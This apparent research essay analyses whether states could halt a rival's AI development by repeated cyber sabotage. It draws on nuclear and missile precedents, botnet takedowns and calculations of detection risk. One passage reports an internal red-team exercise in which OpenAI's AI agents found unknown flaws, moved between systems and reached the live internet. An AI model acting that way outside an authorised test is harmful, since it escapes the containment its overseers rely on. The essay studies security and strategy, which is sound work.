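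If the attacker improves faster than the defender, it needs fewer successful attacks. If each success delays the rival by 10% more than the last, a total delay of six months takes seven successes, and two years takes sixteen. The sixteenth alone would delay the rival by about twelve weeks.

There is some evidence for both patterns. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, and each fix removes a possible way in. OpenAI's pause in September was also shorter than its pause in August. It lasted 11 days instead of 14, or about 80% as long, but two pauses with different causes and scopes don't make a trend.

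OpenAI was still finding holes after weeks of hardening. During the September pause, it set teams of AI agents to attack its research environments. The Tribune quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed those flaws. The test suggests that a well-funded lab can't close every gap in a month or two. It doesn't show how an outsider would have fared, because the agents started inside OpenAI's systems, which a foreign attacker would first have to enter.

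AI is also making attackers better. OpenAI believes that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Defenders can use such models too, and OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon. A state that resorts to sabotage because it is behind in AI will probably have the weaker models. That gives it a reason to attack early, before its rival's defences improve further.

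### When a few weeks matter

One common measure of AI progress is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can reliably complete. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that this length was doubling about every four months, faster than the seven months measured in March 2025, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*. At the four-month pace, three weeks of progress lengthens the tasks by about 13%, so an attack that delayed a rival by three weeks could leave it with a model that handles 89-hour tasks instead of 100-hour ones.

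That is a small handicap. Longer delays matter more because the growth compounds. At the same pace, tasks get nearly three times as long in six months and 64 times as long in two years. Nobody knows whether the pace will last that long, but compounding explains why a state might want a long halt and be unimpressed by a single attack.

A three-week delay matters more to a company that wants to be first. The median stay at the top of research institute Epoch AI's capabilities index is about seven weeks, so the delay could use up nearly half of a typical lead. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls his six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

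But a state that sabotages a rival is trying to change the gap between countries, and Amodei estimates that American companies rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6–12 months. To cancel a lead of that size, China would need between nine and 18 successful attacks if each delayed American work by three weeks, and its own projects would have to continue at full speed throughout. Delaney adds that supremacy depends on how far apart the two sides' capabilities are, not on who reaches a fixed threshold a week early.

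A few weeks could widen that gap much more if AI systems took over AI research. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. If the doubling time fell from four months to one, a three-week delay would open a gap of about 60% instead of 13%.

People at the leading labs disagree about how much AI already speeds up their work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, UNN reports. If so, an attack that only stopped Anthropic's researchers from using AI for three weeks would set them back by up to a week and a half, even if it damaged no training runs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes his company's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and less to automation,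 according to Exame. An attack lasting a few weeks wouldn't undo years of investment. Both claims could be true, since they concern different companies.

Amodei's own proposals suggest how long a delay he thinks matters. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, and UNN reports that he recommends 60 to 90 days. A three-week delay from an attack would be longer than Anthropic's wait and about a third of 60 days. But Anthropic repeats its wait with every new frontier model, so a saboteur would have to succeed again each time to have the same effect.

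Whether the attacker gains anything also depends on how far behind it is. A three-week delay could let an attacker two weeks behind reach a breakthrough first, but one that is a year behind would still get there more than eleven months after its rival.

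## What repeated sabotage did to nuclear and missile programmes

The best evidence on the effects of repeated sabotage comes from weapons programmes, including German heavy water production, Iran's uranium enrichment, North Korea's missiles and Iraq's nuclear programme. Cyberattacks played a part only in Iran and perhaps in North Korea. But all four targets could repair damage or work around it, so the cases give some idea of how long a setback lasts and what the attacker does next.

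### Heavy water in Norway

German physicists needed heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen than ordinary water does, for the kind of nuclear reactor they were trying to build. Their only source was a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. This made the plant a nearly ideal target for sabotage, but the Allies still had to attack it several times.

The first attempt to sabotage the heavy water plant at Vemork, in November 1942, failed when two gliders carrying British commandos crashed. Forty-one men died, including survivors whom the Germans shot. Three months later a small team of Norwegians slipped into the plant, blew up the equipment that made the heavy water, and escaped. The Germans had the plant running again within a few months and guarded it so heavily that Allied planners ruled out a similar raid.

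In November 1943 the Allies sent well over a hundred American bombers instead. Most of the bombs missed the plant, and about twenty Norwegian civilians died. But the Germans gave up production at Vemork and decided to move the remaining heavy water to Germany. In February 1944 Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it across Lake Tinn, killing 14 more Norwegians and four Germans.

The campaign against Germany's heavy water supply succeeded after four operations in 15 months. German physicists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction, partly because they were short of heavy water. However, Germany had already decided in 1942 against an all-out effort to build a bomb, so the sabotage may not have affected whether Hitler got one.

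### Stuxnet

Iran's nuclear programme is the closest precedent for repeated cyber sabotage. The Stuxnet malware, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, targeted Natanz, an underground plant where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas to increase its share of the type of uranium that reactors and bombs use. International inspectors were counting the centrifuges at the time.

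Stuxnet had at least two versions. The earlier one was apparently active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). It could have damaged many centrifuges, but too few at once to make the operators suspicious. The later version probably reached Iran in 2009. It would attack, let the plant run normally for about 27 days, and then attack again. Stuxnet was therefore designed as a series of attacks that could continue only while nobody noticed.

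*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) gives the best early estimate of the damage, based on quarterly reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. The number of centrifuges installed at Natanz peaked at 8,692 in November 2009. Around the turn of the year, Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 of them, roughly 12%. Up to 10% of its centrifuges normally broke each year, so in a few months Iran lost about as many as it might otherwise have lost in a year.

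One section of the plant, with 18 groups of centrifuges, took most of the damage. In November 2009 all 18 groups were either enriching uranium or under vacuum, which usually means the centrifuges were spinning. By the end of January 2010 only seven were. The number recovered to 13 in May but fell to 12 in August, nine months after the trouble started.

Yet the whole plant's output of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, then held steady. Albright and colleagues suggest that the operators may have hidden the damage by replacing broken machines first in the groups that were enriching. They also found signs of a lasting loss of efficiency, because Iran had to feed in more uranium for each kilogram of product. A third of the groups in one section could stand idle for months while the programme as a whole produced more than before, which is an extreme example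 of the gap between downtime and effective delay.

Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation for the 1,000 broken centrifuges, but they couldn't confirm that Natanz used the equipment the malware targeted, and a bad batch of parts could also have caused the failures. They concluded that Stuxnet failed if it was meant to destroy every centrifuge, but may have succeeded for a while if it was meant to set Iran back undetected. In November 2010, after security researchers had exposed the malware, Iran briefly stopped enrichment at Natanz, either because of damage or to clean its systems.

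Later researchers were mostly less impressed by Stuxnet. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, quoted by the Cato Institute, thought it had at best produced "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate". In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Barzashka found the evidence of its impact inconclusive, judged the 2009 version badly timed and not very effective, and thought it might have left Iran better off. According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013), she reasoned that the malware exposed weaknesses Iran might otherwise never have found, and so may have led it to tighten its security.

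A cyberweapon can be an impressive feat of engineering and still delay its victim very little. Stuxnet got into a plant with no internet connection and was built to break machines while hiding from the people running them. Langner (2013), an expert on industrial control systems, concluded in *Stuxnet's Secret Twin* that cyberweapons work, but the engineering alone doesn't show that Stuxnet caused a long delay.

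The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody knows how fast Natanz would have grown without Stuxnet. The Cato Institute points out that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold, from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. That growth rules out a halt but not a slowdown, since the stock might have grown twelvefold without Stuxnet.

Diplomacy then limited Iran's programme far more than the malware had. Iran agreed to freeze parts of the programme in November 2013, and under a fuller agreement in 2015 it removed about two-thirds of its roughly 19,000 centrifuges and gave up nearly all its enriched uranium. Sanctions had put Iran under much heavier pressure than Stuxnet had. At most, the sabotage may have given the diplomats a little more time. David Sanger of The New York Times reported in 2012 that American officials also hoped it would persuade Israel to hold off from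 bombing. If it did, the sabotage was useful even if it hardly delayed Iran.

### Iran from 2020 to 2026

After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran began to exceed its limits and the sabotage resumed. An announcement for a talk by Lindsay at the Hertie School describes Stuxnet as one part of about two decades of discreet campaigns. That seems better than treating it as a single famous attack, because Iran's response to each attack affected the kind of attack that came next.

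In July 2020, an explosion wrecked a building at Natanz where Iran assembled new centrifuges. Iran called it sabotage and said it would build a replacement inside a nearby mountain. In November, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western officials regarded as the former head of Iran's nuclear weapons work. Within days, Iran's parliament passed a law that required uranium enrichment to 20% and restricted international inspectors.

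A blackout hit Natanz in April 2021. In *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, the journalist Kim Zetter explains that operators can restore power easily, but centrifuges have to slow down gradually, and Albright suspected that the sudden stop had broken some of them. Intelligence officials told The New York Times that Natanz might need at least nine months to recover. Within a week, Iran had begun enriching uranium to 60%, its highest level yet and not far from the roughly 90% that weapons typically use.

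Iran presented its move to enrich uranium to 60% as a response to the sabotage. It may have wanted to do so anyway, because it was negotiating with the United States at the time and more highly enriched uranium gave it leverage. Either way, a campaign meant to keep Iran from a bomb was followed by Iran's largest step towards one, which the attackers couldn't undo by causing another blackout.

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60% by 13 June 2025 (Libnanews, *Iran*, 2026). That day Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States joined. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026 and hit nuclear sites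 a second time.

The bombing appears to have stopped Iran's known enrichment plants for longer than any cyberattack did. In October 2026, 16 months after the first strikes, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. But Iran hasn't let inspectors back into the bombed sites, and nobody outside the country can say where the 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium are. Libnanews notes that this isn't evidence that Iran has diverted the material to a weapon.

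The IAEA also doesn't know exactly where Iran's fourth enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant to the agency on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing started. So the attackers did enormous damage to the sites they knew about, but they now know less about what remains.

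The United States and Iran have not reached a settlement either. A ceasefire in April 2026 and a memorandum in June achieved little, as the two sides quarrelled over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and the talks were deadlocked on 1 December, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). Sky News Arabia's *عراقجي* reports that President Trump said in late November that if the United States struck again, it would certainly hit Pickaxe Mountain, though he added that it had seen no real activity there. The 2020 workshop bombing led Iran to start tunnelling at Pickaxe Mountain, so an attack on the site would now have to get through the mountain.

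### North Korea's missiles

In March 2017 David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times that three years earlier President Obama had ordered the Pentagon to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile tests. Many launches then went wrong. The Musudan, a missile designed to reach American bases in the Pacific, had the worst record, failing in about seven of its eight tests in 2016. Supporters of the American programme believed that it had delayed a North Korean missile capable of hitting American cities by several years.

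Missile analysts doubted that sabotage explained North Korea's missile failures. Jeffrey Lewis argued that new missiles often fail, and that North Korea's older ones were still flying well. Sanger and Broad also reported doubts, since poor manufacturing or incompetence could explain many of the failures. They concluded that the United States still couldn't effectively counter the North Korean programme.

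The Musudan's test failures alone can't show whether US sabotage caused them. If a new missile had an even chance of failing each test and the tests were independent, at least seven failures in eight would happen only about 3.5% of the time, which would look suspicious. But the tests weren't independent. If the missile had a bad engine, every test was likely to fail for the same reason, even without sabotage.

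Whatever caused the failures, North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un, reportedly ordered an investigation into possible American sabotage, and his engineers moved on to missiles with a different engine. The first intercontinental missile of this kind flew in July 2017, four months after the Times story. By the end of November, North Korea had tested one that could probably reach anywhere on the American mainland.

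Sabotage may have held these missiles back since 2014, and without it they might have flown in 2015. But if so, the United States didn't turn the delay into an agreement. Kim met Trump in 2018, once the missiles worked, and the talks collapsed the following year. North Korea was testing intercontinental missiles again by 2022.

### Iraq after Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. People often cite the raid as proof that one strike can end a nuclear programme. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making that war easier.

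Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, after two earlier attacks had failed to stop the project. In 1979 saboteurs, probably Israeli, damaged the reactor's core in a French warehouse before France could ship it. In 1980 Iranian aircraft bombed the site but did little harm.

The raid destroyed the Osirak reactor, and France declined to rebuild it. But *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that the raid also prompted Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. According to the summary of her findings in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, Iraq's nuclear work had lacked direction before the raid, and the reactor was poorly suited to making a bomb. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein's government became much more serious about getting a weapon and hid the work.

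The loss of the reactor forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, and its secret programme was grossly inefficient. Braut-Hegghammer still judges that, ten years after the raid, Iraq was close to being able to build nuclear weapons. The Gulf War interrupted the programme, and UN inspectors then dismantled it.

Whether the raid helped therefore depends on what Iraq would have done without it. Those who think it helped assume that Iraq would have used Osirak to get a bomb by 1991. If Braut-Hegghammer is right that Iraq was making little effort to get one before 1981, Israel provoked Iraq into starting a stronger programme than the one it destroyed.

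### What a larger set of attacks adds

The four cases were chosen because they are famous, so they could easily be misleading. In 2011, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps published a study of every attack on nuclear facilities they could find between 1942 and 2007, 16 in all. Peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme, while wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or didn't know where the important sites were. The study covers only uses of force against facilities, so it doesn't show how effective malware would be.

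*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) acknowledges that its data include only two peacetime attacks, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Syria is the best counterexample to the idea that an attacker always has to come back, because Israel destroyed its reactor in one night and Syria never rebuilt it.

Fuhrmann and Kreps argue that the raids on Iraq and Syria had some success because both countries had concentrated their facilities in one place and relied on foreign help. The raid on Osirak made France unwilling to give Iraq more help. They expected an attack on Iran to work less well, because Iran had spread out its facilities, probably had some secret ones, and had enough experts of its own to rebuild fairly quickly.

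This forecast was right that Iran had a plant inspectors still can't find, but as of October 2026 there was no sign of the quick rebuilding it predicted. Iran may be unable to rebuild, or it may expect the United States and Israel to bomb whatever it repairs. If the threat of more bombing is the reason, the strikes will prevent rebuilding only as long as that threat lasts.

### When sabotage gave way to open force

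| Case | Known attacks | Did open force follow sabotage? | Did the delay lead to a settlement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vemork | Four operations in 15 months, the first a failure | Yes, heavy bombing in 1943 | No, Germany fought on until its defeat |
| Iran | Malware, explosions, killings and a blackout, then air strikes | Yes, in 2025 and 2026 | Perhaps it helped in 2013–15, but the agreement didn't last |
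| North Korea | Unknown | No | No, the summits came after the missiles worked |
| Iraq | Sabotage in France, then air raids in 1980 and 1981 | Yes, and again in 1991 | No |

In three of the four cases the attackers moved from hidden sabotage to bombing, usually after the sabotage had done too little damage or its effects had been too brief. This suggests that a state that begins by sabotaging a rival's data centres should decide in advance what it will do if the sabotage isn't enough. Sabotage doesn't always lead to bombing, though, and may delay it. Iran's attackers bombed Natanz about 15 years after Stuxnet, and might have done so sooner without the sabotage.

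North Korea is the exception, and it may be the most relevant case for AI. It could shell Seoul and already had nuclear weapons, so bombing its launch sites risked a catastrophic war. The United States therefore had no stronger option it was willing to use when sabotage fell short, and North Korea finished its missile. The United States and China would be in much the same position if either sabotaged the other's AI development.

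### How an AI project differs

An AI lab can probably recover from most cyberattacks faster than Natanz did. Iran had to manufacture and install new centrifuges, while a lab whose training run has stopped can reload a checkpoint. Labs also get a lot of practice at recovering from ordinary failures. While training its Llama 3 models, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and still got useful work from the chips more than 90% of the time. Iran had designed Natanz so that operators could replace broken centrifuges quickly, which is partly why its output held up.

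The sinking of the ferry on Lake Tinn mattered because Germany couldn't copy the heavy water on board. A company can copy model weights, code and data to several places in a day, and an attacker would have to find every copy. Chips are more like heavy water, since few companies can make the best ones. But they are spread over far more sites than the single Norwegian plant that made the heavy water, at least in a country with several large AI companies.

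Private ownership could make AI projects either easier or harder to stop by sabotage than the programmes above, which all belonged to governments that could keep paying after a setback. An AI company needs customers and investors, and some of them might leave after a serious attack, much as France withdrew from Iraq. But the company's government might also step in with money and protection. If American or Chinese leaders had not seen superintelligence as urgent until then, a foreign attack could drive them to pursue it much harder, as the raid on Osirak drove Saddam Hussein to pursue nuclear weapons, and they would have far greater resources than he did.

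AI also develops much faster than nuclear programmes did. Iraq's slower route set it back by years, and after a decade it still had no bomb. At AI's recent pace, a delay of a given length helps an attacker more than it did in the nuclear cases, but the attacker also has much less time to prepare the next attack. Iran's nuclear sites suffered only a handful of publicly known acts of sabotage between 2007 and 2021, whereas halting a rival's AI development might take 35 in two years. Stuxnet's monthly attacks came closest to that pace, but they depended on the operators not knowing they were under attack.

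The people who attacked Natanz also had the advantage that inspectors counted its centrifuges every few months and the results were easy to obtain. Even so, experts still disagree about what Stuxnet achieved. International inspectors publish no such counts for AI labs, so a state that had just attacked a lab might not know whether it had delayed its rival by two months or two days, or how soon it needed to attack again.

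## What repeated cyber disruption did to networks that could rebuild

Since 2016, governments and companies have attacked several criminal or militant networks online. These networks resemble an AI lab more than Natanz did, because they could copy most of what they needed and restart on other machines. Outsiders can often see how quickly such a network recovers, because its malware or propaganda soon reappears.

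Most of the criminal networks sold a service. Their operators wrote the malware and ran the servers that controlled infected computers, and customers, often called affiliates, paid to use them for theft or extortion. An operator could therefore recover its servers and still lose its business if customers no longer wanted to work with it.

### Islamic State's media

US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, began Operation Glowing Symphony against Islamic State's online propaganda in November 2016. People who took part told NPR in 2019 that they locked the group's media staff out of important accounts and servers on the first night. For months afterwards they caused small problems, such as slow connections, that looked like ordinary computer trouble.

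In its own reviews, Cyber Command claimed to have limited the group's efforts "by imposing time and resource costs", according to Al Arabiya's *US military declassified documents claim ‘success’ in hacking ISIS* (2020). It also reported a "significant reduction" in the online campaign, but heavy redactions hide much of the evidence. In June 2017, The New York Times reported that American officials were disappointed because the group's communications hubs came back almost as quickly as the attackers took them down. Both accounts could be right, since a group that keeps rebuilding its servers has less time to make videos.

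The National Security Archive (2018), a nongovernmental group that publishes declassified records, compared the documents with outside research and concluded that the strategy might be at least partly working. But Islamic State was also losing Mosul and Raqqa at the time, along with many of the people who made its propaganda, so it is hard to know how much of the decline the hacking caused.

Cyber Command planned to copy data from the Islamic State servers it broke into and use it to further the mission. But it lacked the capacity to handle the terabytes it collected, according to an article posted by the National Security Archive. The Defense Post reports that the command also struggled to coordinate with other agencies and get timely approval to attack targets, and that intervention by the National Security Council delayed the operation and made it less effective. A state that needed 35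 well-timed attacks on an AI project could run into the same problems every few weeks.

### How quickly the criminals came back

In October 2020, Microsoft and its partners tried to disable TrickBot, a network of infected computers that criminals used to spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They feared TrickBot could disrupt the American election in November. U.S. Cyber Command attacked it at about the same time, according to CyberScoop's *TrickBot really is on the run after Microsoft, Cyber Command disruption*.

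TrickBot at first seemed largely unaffected. SecurityWeek reports that by 18 October, Microsoft had taken down 62 of the 69 servers it had originally identified, and 58 of the 59 that the operators had since tried to add. A single strike would have achieved very little, because the operators tried to replace almost all the lost servers within a couple of weeks. Microsoft achieved much more by taking down the replacements too.

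The campaign's deadline was the election, which passed without a major ransomware attack, though nobody has shown that the criminals were planning one. A year later, Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security firm Check Point found TrickBot still active and still developing, despite what they called one of the most serious attempts to disrupt it, in October 2020.

Emotet, another network of infected computers, stayed down much longer. Police in several countries took over its servers in January 2021, and on 25 April they removed the malware from the infected machines. Emotet still returned on 15 November, almost ten months after the servers were taken over, and *Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) gives a first-hand account.

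TrickBot, a network that had survived a separate campaign against it, helped to revive Emotet. According to Cisco Talos, TrickBot's servers sent the computers they controlled a command to install a new version of Emotet. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers who thought that the operators of Conti, a ransomware gang, also played a large part in the return. Emotet came back at lower volumes than before, had some busy periods in 2022, and went quiet in the spring of 2023.

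In February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and other agencies seized the servers of LockBit, then the world's most active ransomware group. Its leader opened a new site within five days and was listing victims again before the end of the month. But the group was much weaker. In May the British agency reported that LockBit had 69 active affiliates, down from 194 before the operation, and that its average monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%. The agency was judging its own work, but other researchers also saw LockBit decline that year. LockBit released a new version of its ransomware in September 2025 and began to recover.

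Police had less success with Lumma Stealer, malware that steals passwords and other login details. In May 2025, Microsoft and law enforcement agencies from several countries took down or blocked 2,300 web domains and seized the control panel through which customers used the malware, according to SecurityWeek's *Lumma Stealer Malware Returns After Takedown Attempt*. The operators claimed that police hadn't seized their central server, but that someone had wiped it remotely. Cybersecurity Help's *Lumma infostealer returns after May police crackdown* reports that Lumma showed signs of recovery in early June and was almost back to its old level by July, about two months after the takedown.

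### Operation Endgame

Since 2024, European and North American police have tried to keep disrupting cybercrime through Operation Endgame, a series of actions that Europol, the EU's police agency, helps coordinate. The operation mostly targets malware that lets ransomware gangs into victims' computers. The figures below come mainly from Hackread's *Operation Endgame Disrupts SocGholish Malware Infrastructure*, Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025), the German federal police (BKA) press releases *Operation Endgame* and *Operation Endgame mit weiterem Erfolg*, and Martin's *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year* (2026).

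| Round | Some of the targets | Servers | Arrests, warrants and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | TrickBot, IcedID, Smokeloader | About 100 | Four arrests |
| May 2025 | DanaBot | Over 300 | 20 arrest warrants, over €3 million seized |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT | Over 1,000 | One arrest, over $200 million frozen |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | Over 320 | Over $47 million restricted |
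| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 | None |

The rounds have become more frequent, with a year between the first two and five to seven months between the later ones. Some targets still returned, including DanaBot, which had resurfaced by November 2025, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*. In June 2026 the police also broadened their approach from individual threats to the whole chain of tools that criminals rely on, according to Europol, quoted in ITPro's *‘This operation marked a shift in strategy’*.

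StealC, another password stealer, is a good test of repetition because police acted against it twice in 2026. The security firm SpyCloud, which takes part in Endgame, measured the effect of the first action. In the 30 days before 24 June, StealC infected an average of 389 victims a day. Afterwards the average was 162, with daily infections in single digits on the most recent days in the data. SpyCloud's *Peers Held, StealC Didn't* attributes the drop to the takedown, because infections by rival malware held steady over the same period.

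StealC's rivals held steady, which rules out a slump across the whole market, but StealC's own decline might have continued without the takedown. It averaged almost 9,500 victims a day at its peak in January, and that number had already fallen by more than 90% before the police acted. SpyCloud estimated that the takedown had prevented only about 900 infections by 5 July.

Estimates of the problem's size vary by source. Microsoft linked StealC and Amadey, which often delivered it, to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May, according to Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits StealC and Amadey malware networks* (2026). SpyCloud recorded a few hundred StealC victims a day at about that time, but it counts only infections in which data got out.

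StealC's operators rebuilt over the summer and autumn. *StealC Malware Returns as Stadia RAT After Operation Endgame Takedown* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that StealC's seller returned in late October with a new product that reused older code. In November police took down 102 StealC servers, according to *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (Help Net Security, 2026). The operators had therefore needed less than five months to build a second network large enough to be worth attacking.

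### Whether the targets learned

Lumma's operators adapted after the 2025 takedown. They began to spread the malware through more discreet channels and with better ways of evading detection, according to Trend Micro's *Back to Business*. Clubic's *Démantelé l'année dernière, le malware Lumma Stealer signe son retour* adds that they restarted on different servers with a more fragmented organisation, which gives police fewer large targets.

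The police also learned from the rebuilding. German investigators traced much of StealC's rebuilt network to Virtualine, a hosting company that criminals used because it protected them from complaints. Authorities had shut Virtualine down in October. Carsten Meywirth, the head of cybercrime at Germany's federal police, told reporters that anyone who rebuilds after a police action "leaves new leads that we will pursue". This fits cyber persistence theory, in which neither side's advantage lasts long.

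The best evidence on repetition comes from police action against websites that rent out attacks, which flood a victim's site with traffic until it stops working. Police seized many of these rental sites in two waves, in December 2022 and May 2023. Anh Vu of the University of Cambridge and colleagues found that over half of the sites from the first wave returned, typically within a day, and all of those from the second returned, typically within two days. The first wave reduced attacks worldwide by 20–40%, for about six weeks at most, while the second had little effect.

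That resembles the earlier calculation in which each attack causes less delay than the one before. The sites may have prepared for the second seizure, or the first may have driven out the least committed operators. However, the sites that returned lost 80–90% of their visitors, and some operators quit the business. Repeated seizures seem to have discouraged the people who ran and used the sites, even though the servers didn't take much longer to come back.

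SpyCloud is more optimistic about repeated takedowns, arguing that they raise criminals' costs faster than the market can rebuild and that each operation produces intelligence for the next. This is plausible, but its own data show that total exposure of stolen logins didn't fall when StealC declined, because customers moved to a rival called Vidar.

### What made the damage last

LockBit's affiliates had good reasons to leave even after its site came back. Police had taken over the system affiliates used to log in and left them a message saying police knew who they were. Police announced that LockBit had kept data belonging to victims who had paid to have it deleted, which made future victims less willing to pay. In May 2024 they identified the group's leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and the United States offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest. He remained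 free, but anyone who worked with him now had to worry about sanctions and what the police already knew.

Exposure also hurt Lumma, but only temporarily. Later in 2025, someone published the identities of its alleged core members. Trend Micro says this caused significant upheaval among criminals who deal in such malware. By November, Vidar had overtaken Lumma as the most common malware of this type in SpyCloud's data. But Lumma kept operating, and by early 2026 it was spreading widely again.

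Bad publicity may have done StealC more harm than the June takedown. In January 2026, researchers revealed a flaw in the panel that its customers used, and the largest fall in new victims came at roughly the same time. SpyCloud suggests that customers lost confidence in StealC's security and left. It also notes that Vidar had just released a better product, so StealC might have lost many of them anyway.

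Arrests can remove people whom a gang can't easily replace, but police have made few arrests compared with the number of servers they have seized. Endgame had produced 47 arrest warrants by November 2026, according to Presse Augsburg's *Operation Endgame*, but a warrant has little effect on a suspect in a country that won't extradite him. American authorities caught two TrickBot developers in 2021. The gang retired the malware early the next year, but many of its members carried on with other tools.

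### What would carry over to an AI lab

Most of these pressures would be weak against an AI lab. LockBit's affiliates left because they feared prison, but AI researchers do legal work, and their own police would protect them from a foreign attacker. They also work under their own names, so publishing a list of a lab's senior staff would reveal very little.

Loss of trust might carry over better to AI labs. A bank that gives a lab access to its code could well cancel the contract after a third break-in. But it would probably move to another lab, much as StealC's customers moved to Vidar, and if the first lab were in the United States, the second could be too. Worried researchers could also switch labs. The attacker would then have hurt one company badly but barely slowed the country it was worried about.

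An attacker would also lack the help that police had in these operations. Microsoft could get court orders, and hosting companies and police forces in many countries cooperated. China, for example, couldn't get an American court order to seize OpenAI's servers. It would have to break in each time, while the lab, its suppliers and the American government tried to keep it out. The lab could pay for the best defenders available, and its government could strike back on a scale no malware gang could match.

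In other ways a lab is an easier target. TrickBot's operators could add 59 servers so quickly because they needed only ordinary machines, while a lab needs tens of thousands of advanced chips. A lab also can't hide as StealC's operators did, since its competitors and its government's rivals generally know where its largest data centres are. Damage to scarce hardware could therefore last longer than the effects of any of the server seizures, though it would be much harder to cause.

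Police can also accept a much more modest result. If a gang infects fewer computers for a month, some people keep their savings, even if the gang later recovers fully. A temporary drop in activity is worth far less to a state that wants to halt a rival's AI project.

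## Detection and attribution over many attacks

A state that has to keep attacking must avoid being caught each time it attacks. Each attack gives the victim another chance to catch the attacker, so even a small risk per attack adds up quickly over a series.

To catch the attacker, the victim has to realise that a failure was sabotage and then attribute it, which means working out who was behind it with enough confidence to act. A company can't miss a three-week stop in its main training run, but it might take the stop for an accident or blame the wrong country. If it recognised half of all attacks as sabotage and traced a tenth of those to the right attacker, each attack would have a 5% chance of exposing the attacker.

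### How the risk adds up

Suppose every attack has the same chance of exposure, *q*, and the attacks are independent, so that studying one gives the victim no help with the next. The attacker gets away with a single attack with probability 1 − q, and with all of N attacks with probability (1 − q)^N. So:

*chance of at least one exposure = 1 − (1 − q)^N*

The table covers 9, 35 and 70 attacks. At three weeks of delay per successful attack, nine are enough for a six-month delay and 35 for a two-year halt. The halt takes 70 attacks if half of all attempts fail, and a failed attempt can reveal the attacker just as well as a successful one.

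| Chance of exposure per attempt | After 9 attempts | After 35 attempts | After 70 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 51% | 76% |
| 5% | 37% | 83% | 97% |
| 10% | 61% | 97% | Over 99% |

At 5% per attack, the attacker is more likely than not to have been exposed by the fourteenth attack, about nine months into the campaign. To keep the total risk over 35 attacks below 10%, the chance of exposure would have to be about 0.3% per attack. Nobody has published an estimate of *q* for an AI lab, but an intelligence agency would have to be very confident to promise a figure that low.

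### Linked attacks

Real attacks aren't independent, because attackers reuse tools and methods of gaining access. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* found that attackers who target the general internet population put off deploying new attacks and update their methods slowly. States have more money and patience than these attackers, but a state running 35 operations in two years would still be tempted to reuse what had worked before.

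Reusing methods can lower the chance that an attacker is ever exposed, but it makes exposure much more damaging. Suppose an attacker's methods are equally likely to be good, with a 1% chance of exposure per attack, or poor, with a 9% chance. The average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one exposure in 35 attacks falls from 83%, if each attack carried an independent 5% risk, to 63%, because an attacker with good methods usually avoids exposure every time. If the victim does detect an attack, it can search its old records for the same tools and discover a dozen earlier attacks in a week.

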